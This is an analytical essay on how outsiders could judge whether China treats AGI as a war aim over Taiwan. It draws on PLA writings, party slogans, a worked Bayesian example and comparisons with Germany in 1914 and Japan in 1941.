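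Two of the party's phrases about AI are clearly slogans that the leadership wants everyone to learn. "Intelligentization" has appeared in Xi's orders, a white paper and the PLA's goals for 2027. "AI+" has its own State Council plan, which the leadership has since told officials to carry out. The Five-Year Plan's phrase about exploring pathways to AGI also comes from a high-ranking document, but the leaders have not repeated it in their main statements since, so it looks more like a line in a plan than a slogan.

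That could still change, as one of Wang's cases shows. In 2014 Xi began to argue that the party should give national security the same priority as economic development, which had come first since the Jiang era. Few officials took up his wording, and the next five-year plan again put development first. The party united behind the phrase "integrated approach to development and security" only in 2020. Chinese newspapers used it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021.

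In 2014 no outsider could have known whether the silence meant that Xi had lost the argument, was still making it, or had never cared much about it. Analysts could interpret the six-year gap only after the phrase became common. The same uncertainty applies to AGI today. The leadership has not announced a decision, and outsiders cannot tell from its silence whether officials are arguing about one.

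### Does military writing predict policy?

Fravel studied the nine military strategies that China adopted between 1949 and 2014. He regards three of them, from 1956, 1980 and 1993, as major changes. In his account, senior officers usually push for such a change after a foreign war reveals a new way of fighting, and they succeed only when the party's leaders are united. If officers drive strategy, their writings should give some warning of how it will change.

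In several cases it did.

| Idea | Early appearance | Official adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Defending further forward against the Soviet Union | A lecture by General Su Yu, 1979 | Strategic guideline, 1980 |
| Informatized warfare | PLA discussion in the 1990s | Strategic guideline, June 2004 |
| "World-class" forces | Air force section of a PLA textbook, 2013 | Xi's call for a "world-class military", 2016 |
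| Intelligentized warfare | Chinese papers and newspapers, about 2017 | Xi's guidance to the PLA, July 2020 |

The history of "informatized" is the best documented. After the Kosovo War of 1999, PLA studies emphasised the role of information technology. Jiang called informatization the main characteristic of high-technology war in December 2000, and the CMC wrote it into its strategy in June 2004. A white paper confirmed the change that December. In 2014 the CMC went further and made "informationized local wars" the basis of its preparations, which outsiders learned from another white paper in May 2015, according to *China's New Military Strategy* (Fravel, 2015). A careful reader of the PLA's literature could have anticipated the 2004 change years ahead.

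With "intelligentized", it is less clear whether writers influenced leaders or leaders influenced writers. The term began to appear in Chinese papers and newspapers around 2017, according to NIDS, but the debate took off only after Xi called for an intelligent military at that autumn's Party Congress. He first made intelligentization part of the PLA's official guidance in July 2020, as Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* recounts, and the Central Committee then put it in its proposal for the next five-year plan. Many of the articles on the subject were therefore responses to Xi's statements rather than predictions of them. The air force's theorists were also responding to Xi, who had already called for a strong military when they set out their "world-class" ambition.

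Failed ideas are much harder to trace, because few people write histories of abandoned slogans. The clearest example, from outside military strategy, is "technology leans to one side". In 1953 the Central Committee told all party committees and newspapers to stop using the phrase and to write instead about learning from advanced Soviet science. A possible military example is the "algorithm game", which Senior Colonel Li Minghai of the National Defense University proposed in 2019 as a concept for intelligentized war, according to CCAS's *China-PLA*. The party has not added the term to mechanization, informatization and intelligentization in its formula for modernizing the PLA, though it may survive in more specialised writing. Even official adoption doesn't guarantee that an idea will be fully carried out. After the 2004 guideline, the PLA drafted new combat regulations and 12 outlines for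 joint campaigns, but never issued them.

Without a list of every idea that PLA writers have promoted, nobody can say how often those ideas become policy. Historians chose the successes above already knowing which ideas had become policy. Those cases show that adoption can take several years, and Rong and Hu published their article on AGI only in January 2025, so it is too early to call their idea a failure. But no leader has taken up their theme as Jiang and Xi took up the earlier ones.

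The record also has two gaps that matter for AGI. First, Mao Zedong imposed the 1964 strategy himself, and Fravel thinks he did so to justify reversing economic policy and to attack his political opponents. Military writing would have been a poor guide to that. Second, the party has never let senior officers take charge of nuclear strategy, which its top leaders have worked out with civilian scientists and weapons designers. If Xi came to see AGI as equally important, he might keep officers from taking charge of it too, and the PLA Daily could be the least likely place for a decision to appear.

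All four ideas in the table concern how to fight or what kind of army to build. Military writers did not predict a new reason for going to war in any of these cases.

### Reading too much into a text

China publishes so much that analysts can easily find a quotation to support almost any theory. According to Miller, it published 354 magazines in 1952 and 10,014 in 2015, when it also published 1,906 newspapers and 475,768 books. Some publishers also have to attract readers. Miller singles out Global Times, whose owner also publishes the People's Daily, as a paper of debatable value to analysts. Chen Wenling's call to "seize TSMC" became famous because it was so unusual, so it is a bad guide to what officials normally say.

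Translation can make a text sound more alarming or more exotic than it is. Fravel explains that "informationization" is an awkward rendering of a Chinese word that means the application of information technology. "Preparations for military struggle" is a standard heading in the strategic guidelines, including those from years when Beijing expected peace, though in English it sounds as if war is approaching.

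Readers may also mistake a Chinese account of American ideas for a Chinese plan. PLA writers spend much of their time on foreign armies because that is how the PLA learns. Within days of the end of the Gulf War in 1991, the CMC ordered the whole army to study it. But an army doesn't always want the weapons it studies. Fravel notes that the Kosovo War showed the power of precision bombing, but also that simple tricks such as camouflaging tanks could blunt it. A Chinese article on American military AI could likewise propose copying it, look for countermeasures or just summarize the news.

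Word counts are weak evidence of a leadership's priorities. Analysts noticed that the word "security" appeared 91 times in the party's 2022 congress report, up from 54 in 2017, and some concluded that it had gained on other priorities. The Central Party School's newspaper had already criticised such counting in 2012. Wang argues that repetition within one document means little, and that analysts should look at where a phrase came from, who accepts it and where it appears in party doctrine. By this standard, the Five-Year Plan's single mention of AGI is weak evidence that the leadership ranks it low. The plan's mild verb, "explore", and the lack of repetition in later documents are better evidence.

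### Reading too little into it

The absence of a published plan doesn't show that no plan exists. ChinaFile's *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics* warns that propaganda and censorship filter even the most basic information about what China's leaders think. Under Xi, foreign researchers have also lost some of their access to China's archives and policymaking institutions, and a 2021 law restricts what data can leave the country.

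The defence sector is the hardest to observe. Outsiders might detect a classified AGI project by its need for chips and engineers, but they could miss one that was small or used a commercial laboratory as cover.

Foreign readers tend to skip the party's slogans as dull padding, even though the party chooses those words most carefully. Some also rely on English versions, which often leave things out. The absence of AGI from an English summary of a Politburo session is therefore weaker evidence than its absence from the full Chinese text of a speech by Xi.

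### The PLA's criticism of itself

Some Chinese military writing is surprisingly frank about the PLA's failings. Blasko (2019), in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, collected slogans that the PLA uses to describe them. The "Two Inabilities" are that the force can't fight a modern war well enough and that its officers can't command one well enough. The "Two Big Gaps" separate the PLA's level of modernization from what national security requires and from the world's most advanced armed forces. One of the "Three Whethers" is whether the PLA will stay loyal to the party. Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard counted more than 500 PLA Daily articles between 2006 and 2018 that used these or two similar slogans.

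Blasko, a retired American officer and former attaché in Beijing, doesn't think the PLA is pretending to be weak. Its soldiers study articles about its weaknesses in compulsory political sessions, and none of the five slogans has appeared in the defence white papers that the Chinese government writes for foreigners. If the PLA wanted to fool the Pentagon, it would presumably describe its weaknesses where foreigners could find them more easily.

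The self-criticism shows that the army can lag far behind its slogans. By early 2019 informatized warfare had been official strategy for almost 15 years. Yet an artillery brigade commander said in a Chinese video that he and other officers still worked "with traditional methods" and had not adapted their training to digital equipment. A battalion with China's newest tanks lost an exercise in 2018, which its commander blamed on his men having studied only the older ones. The defence ministry did not announce until November 2020 that the PLA had "basically accomplished" mechanization, the first of its three stages. Beijing had declared the third stage to be on the horizon more than a year earlier. An official call for intelligentized forces is therefore a poor guide to when the PLA will have them.

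The PLA's self-criticism can also be misleading. *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (Blasko 2019) describes the "problem show", in which units report the same old faults to impress superiors who have told them to find some. The slogans are set phrases that officers repeat partly to show loyalty, so a rise in their use may reflect pressure from Xi more than a decline in the PLA. The PLA's actual ratings of its units are probably classified. Johnston's counts also end in 2018, and the PLA has improved since. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk 2026) reports that specialists still disagree widely about how well it would fight.

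Blasko concludes that the PLA's leaders had little enthusiasm for fighting a modern enemy and would rather keep reforming until 2035, Xi's deadline for completing the PLA's modernization. This preference for waiting makes a motive for preventive war somewhat less likely, though the argument weakens as the PLA improves.

### How to judge a newly found text

Readers can test a new Chinese text about AI and war in six steps. The sentence "AGI must be treated as a priority", from Rong and Hu's article in the PLA Daily, is a good example because it sounds like proof that AGI is a war aim.

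1. Find the original and read what surrounds the quotation. Rong and Hu write "AGI" in English letters, so they don't mean general-purpose AI. But they are discussing future military operations, which the short quotation hides.
2. Check who wrote it and where it appeared. A signed article by two military scholars has some authority, but far less than a white paper or a speech by Xi.
3. Work out whose plans it describes. Rong and Hu are advising their own side, which makes the sentence more relevant than a summary of American ideas. They are not reporting a decision that anyone has made.
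4. Look for repetition. Neither Xi's main directives to the PLA nor the 15th Five-Year Plan contains the phrase, and the article had no visible follow-up.
5. Match it to one of the five roles. A technology that matters in operations is an instrument of war (role 4), not a prize (role 1) or something to deny to a rival (role 2).
6. Decide what would make it more important. If Xi used the same words in a speech to the CMC, they would become military policy, but policy about how to fight. Only a different sentence, one that made getting or stopping AGI the purpose of the fighting, would be evidence of a war aim.

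## What evidence would settle the question?

The best evidence would be a record of Xi and his colleagues discussing what would make them call off an attack on Taiwan, and whether a halt to American AGI development would be enough. Outsiders may not see such a record for decades, if one ever exists. Until then, they have to look for actions that the party, the PLA and Chinese companies would take if AGI were a war aim.

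### What to expect under each role

| Role | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prize (role 1) | Units that train to take chip factories intact, and plans to run them without foreign suppliers | Target lists that include the factories or the power stations they need |
| Denial (role 2) | Orders to destroy the factories whatever happens to Taiwan, or warnings to Washington to stop an AGI project | Plans to keep chips flowing to American customers |
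| Timing (role 3) | War deadlines that move after AI advances, with leaders giving AI as the reason | Deadlines that stay put, or that move because of Taiwan's politics |
| Instrument (role 4) | AI in exercises, military budgets and the CMC's guidelines on how to fight | Units that go on training and fighting without it |
| Peacetime goal (role 5) | Money, targets and promotions that depend on progress towards AGI | AGI projects that lose chips and funding to other uses |

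Evidence that Beijing sees TSMC's factories as a prize is easy to overrate, because any conqueror would rather have working factories than ruins. An order to spare TSMC's buildings would be weak evidence, since the PLA would give up little by following it. It would be more revealing if Beijing quietly bought spare parts for the advanced lithography machines that TSMC has and Chinese chipmakers lack. China stockpiles chip components anyway because of the export controls, but it has little use for parts that fit machines it doesn't own, except to copy them.

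Even that would show only that Beijing wanted the factories. Connecting the plan with AGI would require knowing which production lines came first and who would get the chips. A plan to make AI chips before chips for cars, and to supply AI laboratories with the output, would make the connection.

The PLA might also put the factories on a target list just to hurt Taiwan's economy. An order to destroy them even after Taiwan had surrendered would be a clearer sign of denial, because an army that wanted only the island would have no reason to destroy factories it now controlled.

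Beijing would also have the most reason to speak openly if its aim were to deny the United States AGI, because a threat can stop an American project only if Washington hears it. Beijing publicises its red lines on Taiwanese independence for the same reason. No comparable warning about American AGI has come to light. The lack of one is evidence against a policy of deterring the United States from building AGI, but not against a plan for a surprise attack.

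It is hard to tell from timing alone whether AI progress has changed the PLA's timetable, because AI now advances so often that any change would follow some breakthrough within weeks. Showing a link would require evidence of the leaders' reasons or a pattern over several years. The party announced the PLA's 2027 goals in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so a race to AGI is unlikely to explain the original date.

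More evidence for the other two roles would add little, because the PLA's purchase requests and the state's AGI institutes already provide plenty. A huge new AGI budget would matter a bit more, but a government that wanted only economic growth might approve one too.

### Who could see the evidence

| Evidence | Who could see it | Roles it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and central documents | The public | Mostly 4 and 5 |
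| Budgets and purchase requests | The public, in part | 4 and 5 |
| Diplomatic warnings about American AGI | American officials, and the public if either side wished | 2 |
| Stockpiling of chips, chemicals and machine parts | Suppliers and customs officers, and the public in part | 1, or preparation for any long war |
| CMC strategic guidelines | Intelligence services, and scholars years later | 3 and 4, possibly 1 and 2 |
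| Units trained to secure or disable chip factories | Intelligence services, though commercial satellites might show a model factory on a training ground | 1 or 2 |
| War plans and target lists | Intelligence services only | 1 and 2 |
| Changes of timetable after AI advances | Mostly intelligence services | 3 |
| Deliberations among the party leadership | Intelligence services only, unless someone leaks them | All five |

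Evidence about war aims is mostly secret, so the public mostly sees evidence about instruments and peacetime goals. The public record might therefore look much the same whether or not Beijing had secretly made AGI a war aim. A leak could change that, but readers would have to judge whether it was genuine and whether the person speaking in it had any say over a war. If an intelligence agency published only its conclusion, the public would have to trust it on both points.

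### How far a finding should change one's mind

A finding can fit a theory without supporting it, because it may fit a rival theory just as well. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, explain how to ask how likely the finding would be if each theory were true. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which determines how far to shift one's belief:

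odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

They also insist on naming the rival theories. In their example, the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other possible killer is the suspect's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. "AGI is not a war aim" is likewise too vague a rival, because a leadership that wanted Taiwan and didn't care about the factories would behave differently from one that would be glad to have the factories too.

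Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is a secret war aim and a 90% chance that Beijing would fight only for Taiwan. In 1,000 imaginary cases, AGI would be a secret aim in 100, and Beijing would fight only for Taiwan in the other 900.

Suppose Chinese leaders say nothing in public about fighting for AGI. The analyst thinks they would stay silent in 70% of cases with a secret aim, because in the rest someone would let it slip or Beijing would issue a warning. Without such an aim, they would stay silent in 98% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, they would therefore stay silent in 70 of the 100 with a secret aim and 882 of the 900 without one. The chance of a secret aim falls from 10% to 70 in 952, or about 7%.

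Next, suppose an intelligence service confirms that the PLA has a unit trained to seize chip factories. The analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would have such a unit if it had a secret aim, but only a 1% chance if it didn't. Starting again from a 10% chance of a secret aim, 1,000 cases would include 30 with both the aim and the unit and 9 with only the unit, so the chance of a secret aim rises to about 77%. If the analyst has already allowed for the public silence, it rises from 7% to about 70%.

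The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Each figure below is the belief in the first column, updated for only one finding.

| Starting belief | After public silence | After discovery of the unit, if 1% likely without the aim | After discovery of the unit, if 10% likely without the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 23% | 3% |
| 10% | 7% | 77% | 25% |
| 30% | 23% | 93% | 56% |

Silence changes little in any row, because Beijing would probably be silent whether or not AGI was a war aim. How much the discovery of the unit should change an analyst's estimate depends mostly on how often an army that wanted only Taiwan would create one. If the figure is 1%, the discovery is alarming, but if it is 10%, an analyst who started with a 10% probability that AGI is a war aim should still think it probably isn't.

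The higher figure seems more realistic, because the PLA could want such a unit for other reasons. It might want to stop the defenders from blowing up the factories, keep the island's economy alive under occupation, or avoid a global chip shortage that other countries would blame on China.

Armies have created similar units even when they were not fighting to gain the facilities. When Australian troops landed on the island of Tarakan, off Borneo, in 1945, Dutch oilfield engineers followed them ashore with American equipment. According to Time's *OIL*, the engineers had been gathering in the region for more than a year. But the Allies were fighting to defeat Japan, not to obtain Borneo's oil.

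Germany had a much bigger force for the Soviet oilfields. *Oil & War*, a history of fuel in the Second World War, describes "oil commandos" who followed the army into the Soviet Union in 1941. They grew into a brigade of more than 15,000, including prisoners and forced labourers, with 140 trains set aside for its equipment and 200 million reichsmarks for materials. Hitler badly wanted that oil, but the aim in his invasion order was to crush the Soviet Union and push what was left of it far to the east. So even a large seizure force can be evidence that a country values something without being evidence that it went to war for it.

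A failed search for such a unit would also be weak evidence. If intelligence services had only a 50% chance of spotting one, finding nothing would lower the analyst's belief from 10% to about 9%.

Analysts also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A PLA that had trained a unit to seize the factories would order its forces to spare them whatever its motive, so the order would not independently confirm what the unit suggested.

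Fairfield and Charman warn that such numbers are always somewhat arbitrary when the evidence is about a single historical case. They suggest trying several starting beliefs, or publishing only the likelihood ratios and letting readers choose their own starting beliefs. The exercise is mainly useful for finding where people disagree. Two analysts arguing about a seizure unit might disagree only about how often armies create such units for other reasons, which they could study in military history.

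### Germany's September Programme

On 9 September 1914, five weeks into the First World War, the German chancellor's office set out what Germany should demand after beating France. *The September Memorandum* (Bethmann Hollweg, 1914) lists Belgium's reduction to a "vassal state", an indemnity that would keep France from rearming for 18 to 20 years, a customs association that would give Germany economic control of central Europe, and the French iron-ore basin of Briey, which German industry needed.

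The German public knew nothing of this list. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had banned public discussion of war aims, partly to keep the support of workers who believed the war was defensive, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (2017). In the 1920s the German Foreign Office published more than 40 volumes of diplomatic documents, but the editors left out some of the Kaiser's revealing notes and falsified other papers, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*.

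According to the writer David Myton, the historian Fritz Fischer gained access in the 1950s to the government's files on war aims, which were held at Potsdam in East Germany. In a 1961 book, he argued that Germany had deliberately provoked the war in order to expand. The September Programme became his most famous evidence.

The document's date weakens it as evidence. It shows what the chancellor wanted in September, when victory over France seemed near, but not why Germany had gone to war in August. *The September Program* (Thompson, 1978) quotes a letter that Kurt Riezler, the aide who drafted the document, sent from headquarters on 29 August. Riezler wrote that the chancellor had made no final decisions about Belgium or Poland and that "everything is still up in the air". He ruled out annexing several French provinces but made an exception for the mining area.

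Conservative historians, led by Gerhard Ritter, said Fischer had misread his sources. Fischer had other evidence, including a meeting of the Kaiser and his military leaders in December 1912, but historians still disagree about what that meeting meant. By the 1970s most historians had accepted Fischer's view, though later research weakened it. 1914-1918-online now describes the September Programme as a loose collection of demands from different groups and says Germany formed its long-term aims during the war.

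Many of the records that might have settled the argument are gone. According to *Meine Liebe Käthe* (Brown, 2015), Bethmann Hollweg's personal papers are lost, Riezler's brother destroyed his pre-war diaries, and Riezler himself probably rewrote the key entries for July 1914. In 2009, a retired sociologist came across about a hundred of Riezler's wartime love letters in an attic in Baltimore. In one, Riezler wrote that the war was "not actually willed" but "precisely calculated". The historian John Röhl thinks the letters support Fischer's side, but that sentence offers some support to both sides.

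The same problem could arise with Taiwan. Suppose China invaded, and historians later found a party document, written a month into the war, that demanded control of TSMC. Like the demand for Briey, it would show that Beijing wanted the factories once they were within reach. Historians would still need evidence from before the invasion to show that Beijing had gone to war to get them.

### Japan's decision to seize oil

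Japan's case is much clearer. Japan got about 80% of its oil from California in 1937, the year it began a full-scale war in China. In July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He had not ordered a complete oil embargo, but American officials approved no more shipments, so the freeze had the same effect. By September Japan had about 50 million barrels left, enough for less than two years even in peacetime.

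Japan's leaders met in front of the emperor on 6 September and decided to be ready for war by the end of October. They would open hostilities if Washington had not met their demands by early October, according to *Data commentary* from JACAR, Japan's official archive. The American military historian Morton, in his essay *Japan's Decision for War*, calls the shortage of oil "the key to Japan's military situation". The war plan's immediate objective was to capture the Dutch and British colonies in South-East Asia, which had the oil. The attack on Pearl Harbor was meant to stop the American fleet from interfering.

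Japanese planners also wrote that they would suspend all operations if the talks in Washington succeeded, even after the final order to attack. One of Japan's last demands was that the United States supply it with oil. This is close to the ideal evidence about an aim, because it shows what Japan would have accepted instead of war.

However, Japan could probably have had the oil by withdrawing from China, which General Hideki Tojo refused to do. It needed oil largely to hold and extend an empire it already wanted, so even in this case the resource served a larger aim.

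Japan planned to expand southwards before the embargo. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal found that by the beginning of October 1940 Japan had decided to occupy the Dutch East Indies, according to the judgment on ibiblio. The embargo made the decision urgent, so it affected the timing at least as much as the aim.

Japan's planning also shows how quickly preparations can change. Morton notes that in the 1930s neither the Japanese army nor the navy had a specific plan for fighting a coalition of Western powers. They began preparing in late 1940, and their plan was almost complete by 20 October 1941. If a spy found today that the PLA had no plan to seize chip factories, that would be weak evidence of what plans it might have a year and a half from now.

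Some of the evidence was visible at the time. In July 1940 an American oil executive told the State Department that Japan had tried to buy at least 300,000 barrels of high-octane fuel in 48 hours. Japan also wanted large numbers of portable metal containers, and wanted the fuel delivered to ports in southern China, where an advance to the south would begin. These details were more revealing than the size of the orders. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic messages, which let Roosevelt follow the debate in Tokyo over where to attack next, but they did not foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor.

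Once the war began, Japan's choice of objectives confirmed how much it wanted the oil. In February 1942 its paratroopers dropped on Palembang, the main refining centre on Sumatra. Their primary task was to stop the defenders from destroying the refineries, and their secondary task was to take the airfield, according to Lone Sentry's *WW2 Enemy Airborne Forces*. The refineries were much less damaged than the Japanese had first feared.

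Historians had most of the important records within a few years. Between 1945 and 1948, the Tokyo trial and a congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor made public the conference decisions, the memoirs of former prime minister Fumimaro Konoye and the intercepted messages. The army chief of staff's notes of the 1941 meetings were published in Japan in 1967, according to JACAR's *Published Materials*. Ike's *Japan's Decision for War* (1967) made the conference records available in English. Documents still turn up, including one from hours before the attack that the Christian Science Monitor describes in *New memo reveals Japanese leaders' thoughts on eve of Pearl Harbor*, but it bears on the emperor's responsibility for the war rather than on oil.

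### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Historians know so much about both cases partly because Germany and Japan lost. The victors occupied Japan and put its leaders on trial, and Fischer found the German files in Soviet-controlled East Germany. China has nuclear weapons, so nobody is likely to occupy Beijing and open its archives, even if China lost a war over Taiwan. Those archives might also contain less evidence, because Xi could settle a war aim with a handful of colleagues, whereas Japan's leaders argued for months in formal meetings where officials took notes.

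An oil cutoff also pressures a government differently from a chip cutoff. Japan's navy burned about 2,900 barrels an hour, so its admirals could estimate when the fleet would have to stop. If China lost access to foreign chips, its computing power would grow more slowly, but its existing data centres would keep running because chips are not used up like fuel. Beijing also cannot calculate when an American company will build AGI, so it has no comparable date by which it must fight.

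Japan also had fewer alternatives than China has. It produced less than a tenth of the oil it needed, and its synthetic fuel programme was failing. China makes some AI chips of its own and has restricted imports of some American ones. Japan could use captured oil almost at once, whereas TSMC's factories would need foreign parts and chemicals to run. AGI would also take further research, however many chips China had.

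The comparison would become more worrying if China lost every foreign source of computing power, its own chipmakers fell far behind, and its leaders came to believe they knew roughly when the United States would have AGI. Outsiders would be able to see the first two changes, but evidence of the third would probably have to come from inside the party leadership.
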